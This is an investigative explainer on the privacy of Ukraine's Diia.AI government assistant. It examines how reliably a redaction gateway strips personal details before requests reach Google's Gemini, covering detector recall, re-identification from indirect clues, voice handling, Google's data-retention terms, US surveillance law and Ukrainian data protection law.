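Software can find most of the personal details in a chat, but it will miss some. In recent tests, the better tools caught well over 90% of them in short, tidy messages and far fewer in long or carelessly typed texts. The ministry has not published a detection rate for Diia's gateway. Even with every name removed, a message can still identify someone by what happened to them, where and when.

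### How software finds a name

Numbers with a fixed format are among the easier details to remove. A Ukrainian tax number, for example, has ten digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the other nine. A short rule can quickly find ten digits in a row and test whether the last one fits. But if a user mistypes one digit, the test fails, and a rule that requires a passed test will leave the number in the chat, including its nine correct digits.

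Names and addresses have no fixed format, so finding them takes a trained model. Developers give a program thousands of texts with the names marked, and it learns which words and contexts go with them, such as a capitalised word after "my son". It then scores each word in a new message, and the software replaces the words that score above a threshold. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) uses rules to find phone numbers, bank cards and tax numbers, and a model to find names and addresses.

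### Missed details and wrong removals

Developers measure a detector by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of the personal details in a text that the detector finds. If a text contains 100 names and it finds 95, recall is 95%. Precision is the share of the words it removes that are personal details. If it removes 100 words and 80 are personal details, precision is 80%. Some studies combine the two in one score, called F1, which is high only when both are high.

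A missed personal detail goes to Google, and Diia can't take it back. Wrong removals also hurt the service, because Gemini loses information it needs to understand the request. In tests on tutoring chats, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, caught up to 78.1% of personal details, but only about a quarter of its removals were right. It repeatedly flagged mathematics as identifiers. Questions to Diia.AI are also full of harmless numbers, such as tax groups, payment amounts and articles of law.

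Lowering the threshold catches more names but also removes more harmless words. For the citizen, a leak is usually worse than a wrong removal. But developers are more likely to hear about wrong removals, because users complain when the assistant misunderstands them but don't notice when a name has gone to Google. A team that relies on user feedback could therefore set the threshold too high.

### What recent tests found

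Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared four detectors of personal details, including one they had built at Cisco. They adjusted each detector so that, for each type of detail, it raised a false alarm in no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured recall, the share of personal details each detector found, on artificial messages in eight languages, none of them Ukrainian.

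| Type of detail | Cisco | NVIDIA | Fastino | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Credit card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | – |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% | – |

Email addresses are easy to detect because of their distinctive format, while a tax number can look like many other numbers. The comparison favours Cisco's detector because Hsu and Berlin scored all four detectors by the definitions they had used to train it. When they scored the same output by the dataset's original definitions, recall fell by up to 69 percentage points. A recall figure therefore means little unless its publisher also explains what counted as a personal detail.

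People also give details in pieces or disguise them, for example by writing only the end of a number. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, Presidio found 2% of partial details and 7% of disguised ones. It also found only 7% of the most sensitive details, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Large language models are clearly better at this, but those two run in the cloud. To use either in the gateway, Diia would have to send the citizen's original text to another foreign company to have it cleaned for Google. A large open-weight model on the state's own machines would avoid that, but it would need more computing for every message.

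Search queries are perhaps the closest match to what people type into Diia, since they are short and hurried. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) examined the European Commission's measures for anonymising search data that Google must share with competitors. The measures combine a detector of personal details with a rule that lets through only sufficiently common terms. In the Spanish data, several thousand queries still contained a first name with two surnames. Some phone numbers got through because the detector missed them and each group of three digits was common enough to pass. So did misspelled email addresses, some of which contained the owner's full name and year of birth. *Anonymous in Name Only* points out that Spanish offered favourable conditions, because detectors usually do best in widely used languages.

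### Why Ukrainian is harder

Ukrainian names change endings depending on their role in the sentence. Olena's son is Danylo Kovalenko, but a certificate "for Danylo Kovalenko" is *dlia Danyla Kovalenka*. A program that searches only for the dictionary form will miss the name. Many Ukrainians also mix Ukrainian and Russian, sometimes in the same sentence, and Olena might write her own name as Yelena. Some names are also ordinary words. The surname Melnyk means "miller", and Shchastia, a town in Luhansk region, means "happiness". Capital letters help to distinguish names from ordinary words, but people often leave them out when typing on a phone.

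*MultiGraSCCo* (2026) trained detectors on medical texts in several languages and reported an F1 score of 0.935 for direct identifiers in Ukrainian, almost the same as for English (0.936). This suggests that case endings need not be a serious obstacle with enough training examples. But people write differently in chats than in medical texts, so a team needs examples of hurried, misspelled and mixed-language Ukrainian to train a detector for chats.

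The most detailed evidence on a language similar to Ukrainian is for Russian. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) used only artificial texts to test the placeholder method that Diia uses. The best existing tool for Russian, pii-guard, left a personal detail fully visible in only 0.7% of short texts of about 90 characters, but it left at least one visible in 61% of documents with about 30 details each.

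Much of that gap comes from length, because longer texts contain more details to miss. Some of it comes from organisations' names, which pii-guard doesn't look for. If those names aren't counted, the figure falls to 31.5%. The tool leaked something in 89% of documents with typos, double spaces or unusual number formats, compared with 41% of tidy ones.

Beskorovainyi also built a tool on top of two existing ones, and it left a detail fully visible in only 0.3% of the Russian documents. The test favoured the tool, because the same program generated both the test documents and the ones used in development. Still, the result suggests that tuning a detector to the kind of text it will process can improve it a great deal. The ministry is well placed to do that if it has kept users' messages, though using them this way would create privacy risks of its own.

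Restoring the names was harder than hiding them. The tool restored only 94.6% of Russian name placeholders correctly, against more than 99% in English. Most errors were wrong endings, such as the plural "Kharitony" for the surname Kharitonov. In Diia, such an error would usually be embarrassing but wouldn't leak data, and the certificate should still be correct because the name on it comes from the register. It would be worse if a gateway mistook "Danylo" and "Danyla" for two people, because it would give them different placeholders and Gemini would respond as if Olena were asking about two children.

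How well software appears to handle Russian can depend on what counts as finding a detail. Minko and colleagues tested other models on the same 1,810 short texts on which pii-guard did so well. Their best F1 score for names was only 85.2 out of 100 with a model alone and 75.7 with the full system, which adds rules and further processing. The full system's best score for addresses was 68.7. They counted a detail as found only if the software marked exactly where it began and ended, while Beskorovainyi required only that the software cover all its meaningful characters. The looser measure is more useful for privacy, since removing an extra word does not expose anyone.

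Research on Ukrainian has concentrated on other tasks. *Precision vs. Perturbation* (Mudryi and Ignatenko, 2025) reported that swapping a single word for a synonym cut the accuracy of Ukrainian text classifiers by up to 12.6%. The classifiers sorted reviews, headlines and social media posts and did not look for names. But a name detector relies on the words around a name, so it may also become less accurate when people phrase a request unexpectedly.

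### What an error rate would mean for Diia

At Diia's scale, even a small error rate could let thousands of personal details through to Google. In May 2026, Borniakov cited a figure of 6 million requests, dev.ua reported. If 5% of those requests, or 300,000, each contained one personal detail, a gateway with 99% recall would let 3,000 details through, and one with 95% recall would let 15,000 through. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has published the real share.

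Many messages would contain more than one personal detail, such as a name, an address and a phone number. If the gateway finds each detail with probability *r*, and its misses are independent, a message with *n* details has a 1 − *r*ⁿ probability of leaking at least one.

| Recall | Leaking requests, one detail each | Leaking requests, three details each |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 300 | 900 |
| 99% | 3,000 | 8,900 |
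| 95% | 15,000 | 42,800 |
| 75% | 75,000 | 173,400 |

Misses are probably not independent, because someone who misspells one name in a hurry is likely to misspell the next one too. That would lower the three-detail figures somewhat. The 6 million may also be too high for the portal. The lower official count was about 2 million messages, and using it would cut every figure in the table by two thirds. But both counts cover only the period before the app opened to millions more people.

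The ministry has published neither the gateway's recall nor the number of requests that leaked personal details. *SurrogateShield* (2026), a study of a similar system, measures the share of queries in which at least one real personal detail reaches the model unchanged. This measure would suit Diia well, and the ministry could calculate it without exposing anyone by sending several thousand invented messages through the gateway and searching the output for the invented names. The messages would need to include typos, mixed Ukrainian and Russian, and numbers in odd formats, because almost any tool would do well on tidy ones.

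### Why Diia may do better than the tests

Most requests to Diia.AI are probably as simple as "I need an income certificate", which contains no personal details for the gateway to miss. If people follow the launch advice to leave out personal data, the true share of requests with a personal detail could be well below 5%. The many attempts to break the bot probably also contained few real names.

Diia can add register data to a certificate without sending them to Gemini, so protecting the most sensitive data the state holds need not depend on a name detector. If the detector missed something, only what Olena had typed would be exposed. That might include her son's name and address, but not her whole tax history.

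Unlike the tools in these tests, Diia can look up the user's own name, tax number and address, and perhaps those of their children, and then search the message for those details in every grammatical form. This should catch most of what people write about themselves and their families, even if they don't use capital letters. It would not catch details about a neighbour, an employer or a commanding officer. Neither the ministry nor Kitsoft has said that the gateway works this way, but if it doesn't, adding this search would be an easy improvement.

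### When a message without names identifies someone

Suppose a user writes: "I'm a sergeant from Address 1. I lost my leg on 3 March. What payments can I get?" The gateway has replaced the village's name with "Address 1". But if an earlier message in the same chat mentioned the only school in the district with a new bomb shelter, someone who knew the area could work out the village. If the village had, say, 900 adults, of whom 60 served in the army, five had been wounded and one had lost a leg in March, these details together would identify him to his neighbours, though each is harmless alone. Whether such text still counts as personal data is a legal question.

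Software finds such indirect clues less reliably than names. In *MultiGraSCCo*, the F1 score in Ukrainian was 0.797 for indirect identifiers and 0.935 for direct ones, and the gap was about as large in English. Almost anything can be a clue in the right context, which makes clues harder to recognise than names.

Language models have made it much easier to put the clues together. Beskorovainyi cites experiments by Staab and colleagues in which models inferred personal attributes from text without explicit identifiers. An attacker no longer needs someone who knows the village to read every message, because a model can search thousands for those that point to a particular person.

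*RAT-Bench* (2026) tests anonymisation tools by whether a person is still identifiable afterwards, and its examples show what the tools leave behind:

- One tool removed "Montana" from a sentence about where the speaker lived but left it in a remark about Montana winters.
- A tool based on the language model Llama removed a child's name and street address and left his full date of birth.
- A third removed the words "U.S. national" but left the speaker's account of taking the oath after college, which still suggests that he or she is a naturalised citizen.
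- Microsoft's Azure tool hid the words "work" and "worker" and left the speaker's occupation in full.

A language model can also remove clues. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) includes a method in which a model receives a text and a list of what someone could infer from it, then rewrites the text to prevent those inferences while changing as little as possible. For example, it may turn "my husband and I" into "my partner and I". This suits a court judgment or an online post better than a request to the state, because the gateway can't delete the details that decide which service a person needs. A woman asking about a widow's pension has to say that she had a husband, and the sergeant has to mention his injury because the payment depends on it.

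The gateway could still make some details less exact. Gemini probably doesn't need the day of the injury to explain which payments exist, so "in 2026" would do. It doesn't need the name of the village either, only whether the village is on the official list of combat areas, which Diia could check itself and add to the placeholder. The ministry has not said whether the gateway does any of this. Public descriptions mention only identifying information and personal data, which may or may not include ranks, injuries and dates.

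### Soldiers, displaced people and front-line residents

These risks are greater in Ukraine than in most countries because an enemy army could use the information. A soldier who asks about compensation may reveal their unit, where it was fighting and how badly they were hurt. Ukrainian military units have designations such as A1234, which a simple rule could find. But soldiers often use a nickname or part of a brigade's name instead, and a detector trained on ordinary business texts is unlikely to detect those.

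Displaced people often have to mention both the place they left and the place where they live now. In a July 2026 column for 24 Канал, Valeriia Koval gave "How do I get a displaced person's certificate?" as an example of what people can ask the assistant. That question reveals nothing about the person asking it. But if the user goes on to mention a small occupied town, a house there and a mother who stayed behind, those details could put the mother in danger, even though she has never used Diia.

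Some messages from people near the front are sensitive regardless of who wrote them. Fedorov's example of a good request was that a rocket had hit the user's house. If the message includes a street and a time, the army that fired the rocket can learn from it where the rocket landed, even if the resident's name has been removed. A gateway designed for privacy would also need to treat the place and time of an attack as sensitive.

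Russia could read the messages only if someone first got them from Google or Diia. Similar details are far easier to collect from Telegram, where people publish them every day. But those people choose to make the details public, while people writing to the state have good reason to expect that nobody else will read their messages.

### Voice

Personal details are harder to remove from a recording than from text, because the program that transcribes the recording for the gateway receives Olena's voice and everything she says. Her voice is a personal detail, because people who know her could recognise it and software could match it to other recordings. The recording may also pick up other people's voices in the background. According to the ministry's July announcement, the assistant filters out noise while the user speaks, and voice mode works only after the user confirms it in the settings.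 The announcement doesn't cover what happens to the recording.

The plan to use ElevenLabs went ahead, though so far only on the portal. Fedorov announced the partnership at the IT Arena conference, according to Digital State UA's *Ukrainian government services to «speak» via AI*. GovInsider's *Ukrainian residents can now speak to its government portal Diia.AI* reported that the first joint prototype was a chatbot with Fedorov's voice. He then met ElevenLabs chief executive Mati Staniszewski in November 2025 to agree on further work, according to the ministry's *Voice AI in Diia* (2025). In February 2026 the ministry's AI chief showed early versions of voice services at the company's London summit, according to *Ukrainians will be able to communicate with the government by voice* (2026). The portal got its voice mode in July.

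In a column from the same month, Koval says people can already speak to the assistant in the app, which conflicts with later reports that the app had no voice mode by November. She may have meant the dictation button on a phone's keyboard, which works in almost any app. In that case, the phone's own software turns the speech into text, and Diia has no control over where that happens.

It is still unclear who transcribes speech on the portal. The ministry credits ElevenLabs with the opposite task, turning text into speech. Kitsoft's *Diia.AI Now Supports Voice Conversations* lists the interface, the microphone permissions and the connection to Diia's services as Kitsoft's own work, but not transcription. ElevenLabs is the most likely candidate, because GovInsider says it powers the voice features in general and it has its own speech recognition model. According to dev.ua, ElevenLabs said this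 model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at transcription, so Gemini can also do the job. If Diia used Gemini for this, Google would receive the recordings before the gateway had removed any personal details.

Where the transcription software runs matters as much as which company made it. If it runs on the state's own machines, the recording need not leave them. If it runs in ElevenLabs' cloud, the company receives people's voices and everything they say. The ministry has not said where it runs.

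Reading answers aloud can also expose personal details. To read out Olena's insurance record, the speech software needs text containing her real details, because "Person 1 has 14 years of insurance" would make no sense to her. If that software runs in a foreign cloud, the record leaves the state's systems even if it was never sent to Gemini. Diia could avoid this by showing personal figures only on the screen and reading out the rest, but the ministry says the assistant speaks the same response that it displays.

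Transcription also makes it harder for the gateway to find personal details. The software may misspell an unusual surname or write a phone number out in words, and detectors miss the most in text like this. Diia.AI may also start accepting photographs. In October 2026 the ministry's *News and events* page announced "Photos in Diia chat", though this could refer to the separate support consultant. A photograph of a damaged house can show a street sign or a neighbour's face, and a program that searches text for names will find neither.

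## What may Google keep, and who could demand it?

Google needs the ministry's permission to train its models on what Diia sends to Gemini. By default, Google keeps that text for up to 24 hours, and under some contracts it can keep suspicious requests for up to 90 days. Customers can avoid most of this storage, but the ministry has not said whether it does. American authorities could order Google to hand over any data it holds, even on a server in the European Union. If the gateway has worked, the requests they receive would not include names, but their timing and subject can also reveal a lot.

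### What Google keeps under its business terms

Google renamed Vertex AI in April 2026. Its official name is now Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's summary of changes to its terms.

Google Cloud promises in its service terms not to train or fine-tune any model on customers' data without their prior permission or instruction. This supports the ministry's statement of February 2026 that Gemini does not learn from users' data. If the ministry chose to fine-tune its own version of Gemini on citizens' chats, that would count as an instruction, but only the ministry and those it authorised could use the resulting model.

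Google also promises not to store a prompt, the text a customer sends to the model, outside the customer's account for longer than it reasonably needs to create the reply. But Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several situations in which Google keeps prompts after the reply.

The most common way Google keeps data is caching. Diia probably sends Gemini the same standing instructions and list of services with every request. The platform can save its calculations for that text and reuse them when the next request begins the same way. This makes replies faster, but the platform also saves what the citizen typed. Google keeps this material in memory and, on some models, writes the calculations to disk in encrypted form when the memory is full. It deletes everything within 24 hours, doesn't share it with other customers' projects and doesn't train on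 it. The calculations on disk are lists of numbers, but someone who also had the model could probably reconstruct much of the text from them.

The ministry's February promise about storage therefore holds for the whole platform only if the ministry has turned caching off. An administrator can do this with one command and check the setting with another. The ministry could publish the result without helping an attacker.

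Google also monitors requests for abuse. If its automatic filters detect suspicious activity, Google may log the prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them, according to Google Cloud's page on abuse monitoring. The logs stay in the region the customer has chosen. Many people have tried to break Diia.AI, and such attempts are likely to set off the filters. An honest message about shelling or an unexploded mine might do so too. Since Diia probably sends earlier messages with each new one, a log could contain much of a conversation, including any name the gateway missed.

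Google logs prompts in this way only for customers who use its cloud under the standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract, are exempt by default. In August 2026 Google Cloud still offered other customers a form to request an exemption, but by November its page no longer mentioned one for Google's own models.

Different rules apply if Gemini searches the web. When a customer uses Grounding with Google Search, which bases answers on search results, Google logs queries derived from the prompts for up to three days, and the customer can't turn off this logging. Google says it does not associate the logs with a customer or user, but the words of a query can still identify someone. With a similar feature for Google Maps, Google keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. No official has said that Diia.AI uses either feature, and its developers describe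 a search of official texts instead.

To reach zero retention, the ministry would have to:

- have a Master Agreement or some other exemption from abuse logging
- turn off caching
- avoid grounding in Google Search and Google Maps (Google offers a separate web search feature that doesn't keep these logs)
- leave the optional logging of requests and responses switched off
- tell Google's Interactions API not to store conversations, if Diia uses it, because it stores them by default
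- leave session resumption off in Google's live voice interface, if Diia uses that, because it keeps text and audio for up to 24 hours

If Diia.AI is built the way it appears to be, only the first two require deliberate action. Diia saves the portal's chats itself, so it has little reason to let Google store them too.

### How the consumer app and free developer access differ

The ministry's assurance about the "public" Gemini model reflects a real difference, because Olena would have much less protection if she pasted her request into Google's own Gemini app.

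| | Vertex AI | Consumer Gemini app | Free developer access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Google train on the text? | Only with the customer's permission | Yes, by default | Yes |
| Who may read it? | Authorised staff, if a filter flags it and the online terms apply | Reviewers read a sample | Reviewers may read it |
| How long does Google keep it? | Up to 24 hours by default, or 90 days if flagged | 18 months by default, and up to 3 years if reviewed | No period in the 2024 terms |

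Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) asks people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google keeps chats that reviewers have read, even after the user deletes them. If a user turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback.

Programmers can try out Gemini in their own software through a separate service, free developer access. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) bars them from submitting personal information through it. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, found that a version dated March 2026 still contained the passage on human reviewers. For developers in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries), Switzerland and Britain, Google applied the stricter rules for paying customers even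 to free use. It did not do so for Ukraine, so a Ukrainian agency that tested a chatbot through free access could have given Google the right to train on its test messages.

### Do the free tokens change the terms?

Kyslyi told Marchandon and Lo Nostro that Google gives Ukraine free tokens for Diia.AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for usage. Developers who use Gemini for free get weaker privacy terms, so it is reasonable to worry that the same applies to Diia.AI.

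Free use probably doesn't let Google train its models on Diia.AI's data. Diia.AI uses Vertex AI, a Google cloud product that the terms for developer access do not govern. The cloud terms protect all customer data from training, with no exception for free use. Free use can affect other rights, however. For example, Google normally defends cloud customers against copyright claims over what Gemini writes, but not if the service is free.

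Since December 2025 the cloud terms have also included conditions for governments that accept free trials. The government must confirm that anti-bribery and conflict-of-interest rules allow it to accept the trial, and may use it only for official purposes. Google states that it expects no payment or favourable treatment in return. It is unclear whether the tokens for Diia.AI come under these trial terms or a separate agreement.

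The contract would show this, but the ministry and Google don't quote it in their announcements about Diia.AI or say whether it is a Master Agreement. Because Ukraine pays nothing, the deal may not appear in Prozorro, the system in which Ukrainian public bodies publish their purchases. It is also unclear whether the account belongs to the ministry, the state enterprise Diia or a contractor.

Google's standard terms bar customers from using its generative AI in online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Yet the AI tools planned for the school platform Mriia are also meant to run on Gemini. This is one hint that Google and the ministry have agreed different terms, though perhaps only teachers will use the tools.

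### What "servers in the EU" means

Kyslyi said that Diia reaches Gemini through servers in the European Union. This could mean that Google stores the text there, that the model runs there, or only that the connection enters Google's network there.

Google Cloud stores data in the location the customer chooses, but where the model runs depends on the endpoint, the network address to which the customer's software sends its requests. Google processes requests in the EU if Diia uses an EU endpoint, but may process them anywhere in the world if Diia uses the global endpoint.

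Kyslyi most likely meant an EU endpoint. But Google accepts connections to the global endpoint as close to the customer as possible, and for Ukraine that place would probably also be in the EU. His statement could therefore be accurate even if the model sometimes ran on another continent. The ministry could settle this by naming the endpoint it uses.

Google's data protection commitments also depend on the version of Gemini. Diia.AI launched on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which in October 2026 was not on Google's list of models with regional processing. The ministry has probably moved to a newer model. If it chose a preview version, Google's data processing terms and its promises about storage location would normally not apply, and Google advises customers not to use previews for personal data.

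Even if Google stores and processes everything in the EU, an American company still controls it. European authorities can also make demands of Google, and European data law may protect the text, but neither removes American jurisdiction. Storing data in the EU also doesn't give the ministry all the rights of an EU customer. In its terms, Google promises to describe how it prevents foreign governments from accessing non-personal data in the EU in breach of European law, but only for customers with a billing address in the European Economic Area, which a Ukrainian ministry presumably doesn't have.

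### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, requires a provider under American jurisdiction to comply with a valid order for data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The law grew out of a case in which Microsoft argued that a warrant obtained by US prosecutors did not cover emails it stored in Dublin. Congress passed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. If the ministry's contract is with a European subsidiary of Google, a US court would probably still find that the American parent controls the data.

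Under the Act, American officials can demand data from foreign servers only as part of a criminal investigation, and they generally need a warrant from a judge to read the content of messages. The standard is lower for records such as times and network addresses. Google can ask a court to cancel or narrow an order, but a court can also forbid Google to tell the customer, so the ministry might not find out.

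Zero retention is a strong defence because the order covers only what Google already has. Investigators can require a company to preserve existing records for 90 days and then renew the request, but they can't use this power to make it record future messages. If the ministry has turned caching off and Google keeps no abuse logs, Google would have almost no text to hand over. With the default settings, investigators might get the past day's requests if they acted quickly.

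### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government compel American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad for intelligence rather than criminal investigations. A special court approves broad categories of intelligence and the rules for collecting it, usually once a year. Intelligence agencies then choose targets without individual warrants. Foreign governments are one of the approved categories, so a Ukrainian ministry's cloud account could in principle be a target, though there is no public evidence that it has been.

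Zero retention helps less against Section 702, because the government can require a provider to hand over a target's communications as they arrive. The provider normally has to keep this secret.

The law's future was in doubt for much of 2026. In April, Congress gave itself ten more days to agree on reforms, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. More postponements followed. By 12 June, an attempt to pass another temporary extension had failed and the law was about to expire, ABC News reported in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

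CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted a dispute over what a lapse would mean. Under the law's transition rules, authorisations the court has already approved can continue until they expire, so collection need not stop on the day the law lapses. The argument over reform also continued, with Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, calling reform overdue in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (2026, updated in October).

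The reform that caused the deadlock would do little for Ukrainians. Its supporters wanted the FBI to get a warrant before looking at Americans' information in the collected data. The agencies could still target foreigners abroad, including Ukrainians in Kyiv. If Section 702 lapsed permanently, the government could still use other surveillance powers, including some that require a court order for each target.

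### What a request without names can still show

Suppose an American agency obtained Olena's request from Google. If the gateway had worked, the agency would read that someone needed a residence certificate for "my son Person 1, Address 1". Diia holds the list of placeholders, so the agency would have to ask Ukraine for it or identify Olena in another way.

One way is to compare timing. Google can see when each request arrives, though it presumably sees the network address of Diia's server, not of Olena's phone. Her mobile operator can see when her phone contacts Diia. Someone with both records could try to match them.

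This works better when fewer people are using the assistant. The portal received about 300,000 requests a month in the autumn of 2025, or about one every nine seconds. At that rate, a match to within two seconds would often leave only one candidate. The app is much busier. If each of the 3 million people who used it in the first month sent two messages, Google received more than two a second, and a two-second window would contain about five. But if Olena sent a second message, few of the other four people would be likely to write again when she did. Google could link her two messages if Diia sent the first one again with the second.

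This kind of matching takes effort, and an agency would hardly do it to learn about a residence certificate, but it might to learn about a soldier or an official. Ordinary use of the app makes matching harder, because phones also contact Diia to open documents or pay fines.

Since November 2026, customers have been able to add a label identifying the individual user to each Gemini request, to help with abuse monitoring, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*. If Diia used a permanent label for each person, Google could link everything Olena asked over several months, even without knowing her name. There is no evidence that Diia does this, and it could avoid the problem by using a new label for each chat.

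The requests could also be revealing in bulk, even if nobody identified a single user. Gemini's replies name the service each person needs, so they are easy to sort by subject. A sudden rise in questions about war-damaged homes would show that an attack had done serious damage. Questions about payments for wounded soldiers or for the families of the dead could show whether losses were rising, which Ukraine has good reason to keep secret. If the requests also named regions, an analyst could roughly map the damage and losses.

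An outsider would need the text, or at least the names of the services, to count subjects in this way. The number and length of requests alone reveal much less. Zero retention would therefore make it hard to reconstruct past trends, but someone who received the requests as they arrived could still count subjects. The gateway can't hide the subject of a request, because Gemini can't answer without it.

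### Which safeguards work while Gemini reads a request?

The ministry said in February that Gemini is "certified to the highest security standards", but it did not name them. Certification under a standard such as ISO 27001 means that auditors have checked how a company manages security, which is useful evidence that Google takes care to keep intruders out. It does not show how the ministry has set up its own account, and it does not exempt Google from lawful orders to hand over data.

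Google also says it contests government demands it considers too broad and tries to direct officials to the customer first. In 2017 it refused to comply with two American warrants for emails stored abroad, and a federal judge in Philadelphia ordered it to hand them over. The CLOUD Act has since removed the main argument Google used in that case. Google can still challenge an order on other grounds, but the ministry would be relying on Google's lawyers to do so.

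Technical safeguards don't depend on winning in court, but most of them protect only stored data.

| Safeguard | Stored data | Data that Gemini is processing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | Leaves almost nothing to hand over | No protection |
| Keys the customer manages in Google's cloud | Some protection, but not for caches on disk or abuse logs | No protection |
| Keys the customer holds outside Google | Strong protection where the service supports them | No protection |
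| Confidential computing | No protection by itself | Strong protection, if Gemini runs this way |
| Diia's gateway | Hides the details it finds | Hides the details it finds |

If the ministry held the only encryption key and kept it outside Google, Google couldn't open the stored files without that key, even under an order. But the software has to decrypt a request before Gemini can process it.

Confidential computing is designed to protect data while a model is working on it. Special processors keep the data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a protected part of the chip, where even the company that runs the machine shouldn't be able to see it. The customer can also check which software is running there before sending anything. Neither Google nor the ministry has said that Diia.AI's requests run on such processors. If they don't, the gateway is the only one of these safeguards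 that protects Olena's name while Gemini works on her request.

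## Which laws apply, and who checks the ministry's claim?

Under Ukraine's data protection law, the ministry is responsible for what people type into Diia.AI, and the parliamentary Ombudsman can inspect how it handles those messages. No one outside the ministry appears to have published a check of its claim that personal data does not reach Gemini. Ukraine must adopt the EU's data protection rules to join the bloc. Under those rules, a request with the names replaced is still personal data for the ministry, because the ministry can restore them. Whether it is personal data for Google depends on what else the message reveals.

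### The ministry's duties

The main statute is the 2010 Law on Personal Data Protection. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The ministry is the controller of Diia.AI's chats because it decides what the assistant does and which suppliers it uses.

Three months before the launch, the ministry published a guide for developers, *Рекомендації з відповідальної розробки систем із використанням технологій штучного інтелекту* (2025). According to the guide, a controller must:

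- define the purpose of the processing, and ask people again if it relies on their consent and the purpose changes
- choose a valid legal basis
- check that the data are accurate and collect no more than the purpose requires
- let people see their data, object to the processing and demand deletion
- tell people when it passes their data to third parties
- protect the data with technical and organisational measures

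The gateway helps with security and with limiting the data Google gets, but it doesn't help the ministry meet its other duties. If the ministry saves Olena Kovalenko's chat so that she can return to it, and later uses the chat to improve the assistant, it is using her data for two purposes and should tell her about both.

The law also protects people who have never opened Diia. The guide warns developers that a contract with one person is not a legal basis for processing another person's data. Olena also can't consent on behalf of a neighbour whose name she types. A public body has a firmer basis if the law gives it a task that requires the data.

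Health data get extra protection, so the wounded sergeant's question is legally more sensitive than Olena's. Controllers must notify the Ombudsman within 30 working days of starting any processing that poses a special risk, which includes processing health data. The Ombudsman publishes these notices. The ministry has not said whether it submitted one for Diia.AI.

### Can Google be the ministry's processor?

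A controller can give work to a processor under a written contract that sets the purpose and extent of the processing. State bodies have less choice of processor than companies because Article 4 of the 2010 law has traditionally limited them to state or municipal enterprises under their own management.

The state enterprise Diia fits this rule, but Google doesn't. The 2022 Law on Cloud Services provides for private companies to serve state bodies, so it may allow providers that meet its conditions. The ministry has not explained how it reads the two laws together. If no exception covers Gemini, the ministry can lawfully use it only if Google receives no personal data. The ministry would then break the law as well as its promise whenever the gateway missed a name. This may be one reason officials have worded the promise so absolutely, though none has said so.

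Voice mode could break the same rule on processors if ElevenLabs transcribes the recordings in its own cloud.

Under Article 29, which covers transfers abroad, Ukraine treats countries as safe if they belong to the European Economic Area or have signed the Council of Europe's data protection convention. The United States meets neither condition. Processing on servers in the EU therefore meets the basic rule, but access from the United States would need another ground, such as the user's unambiguous consent or guarantees from the controller that protect private life.

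### Foreign clouds

Parliament passed the Law on Cloud Services on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. The law sets out how state bodies may buy cloud services and what providers must do to serve them. In March the Cabinet adopted Resolution 263, which allowed ministries and other public bodies to keep state data and registers in clouds and data centres abroad during martial law.

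This permission resolves few of the legal questions about Diia.AI. It concerns where the state keeps its data and does not suspend the data protection law. Sending a citizen's question to a model is also not clearly the same as hosting a register. Because the permission is tied to martial law, the ministry will need another legal basis after the war for anything that depends on it.

It is unclear whether any government resolution covers Diia.AI itself. According to dev.ua's *Artificial intelligence will speed up the work of ASCs*, the Cabinet adopted a resolution that officially allows AI in a related product, the platform used by staff at administrative service centres. The AI will search legislation, give staff hints during consultations and help train them. The article mentions Diia.AI only as an earlier project.

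If a tool for officials needed explicit permission, an assistant that talks directly to citizens would seem to need it more. But Cabinet Resolution 1137 of 2019 already regulates the Diia portal, and the ministry may consider that enough because the assistant is mostly a new way to order existing services. This matters because Ukraine's constitution allows state bodies to act only as the law provides. A resolution for the assistant could also specify what Diia may send to an outside model and how long it may keep the chats, which no public document now does.

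### The Ombudsman's powers

Parliament appoints the Ombudsman, who is therefore independent of the ministry. The office can inspect a controller, demand documents and order it to correct a violation. It can't impose a fine itself, so it has to draw up a formal record, called a protocol, and send it to a court, which decides whether to impose one.

The office drew up no protocols on data protection in 2025, according to a civil society coalition's report summarised in ZMINA's *Ukraine lacks independent regulator for personal data protection, shadow report concludes* (2026). ZMINA, a Ukrainian human rights centre, was a partner in the report. That year the office received 2,262 appeals about personal data, 1,422 of them about unlawful processing. It carried out 98 inspections and issued 75 orders. Material it sent to investigators led to 35 entries in the register of criminal investigations.

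The Ombudsman could inspect Diia.AI under the present law. Inspectors could test the ministry's claim most directly by asking for a sample of the requests that Diia sent to Vertex AI and searching them for names. But the Ombudsman's 98 inspections a year have to cover all the country's ministries, hospitals, banks and shops, and examining a gateway requires engineers as well as lawyers.

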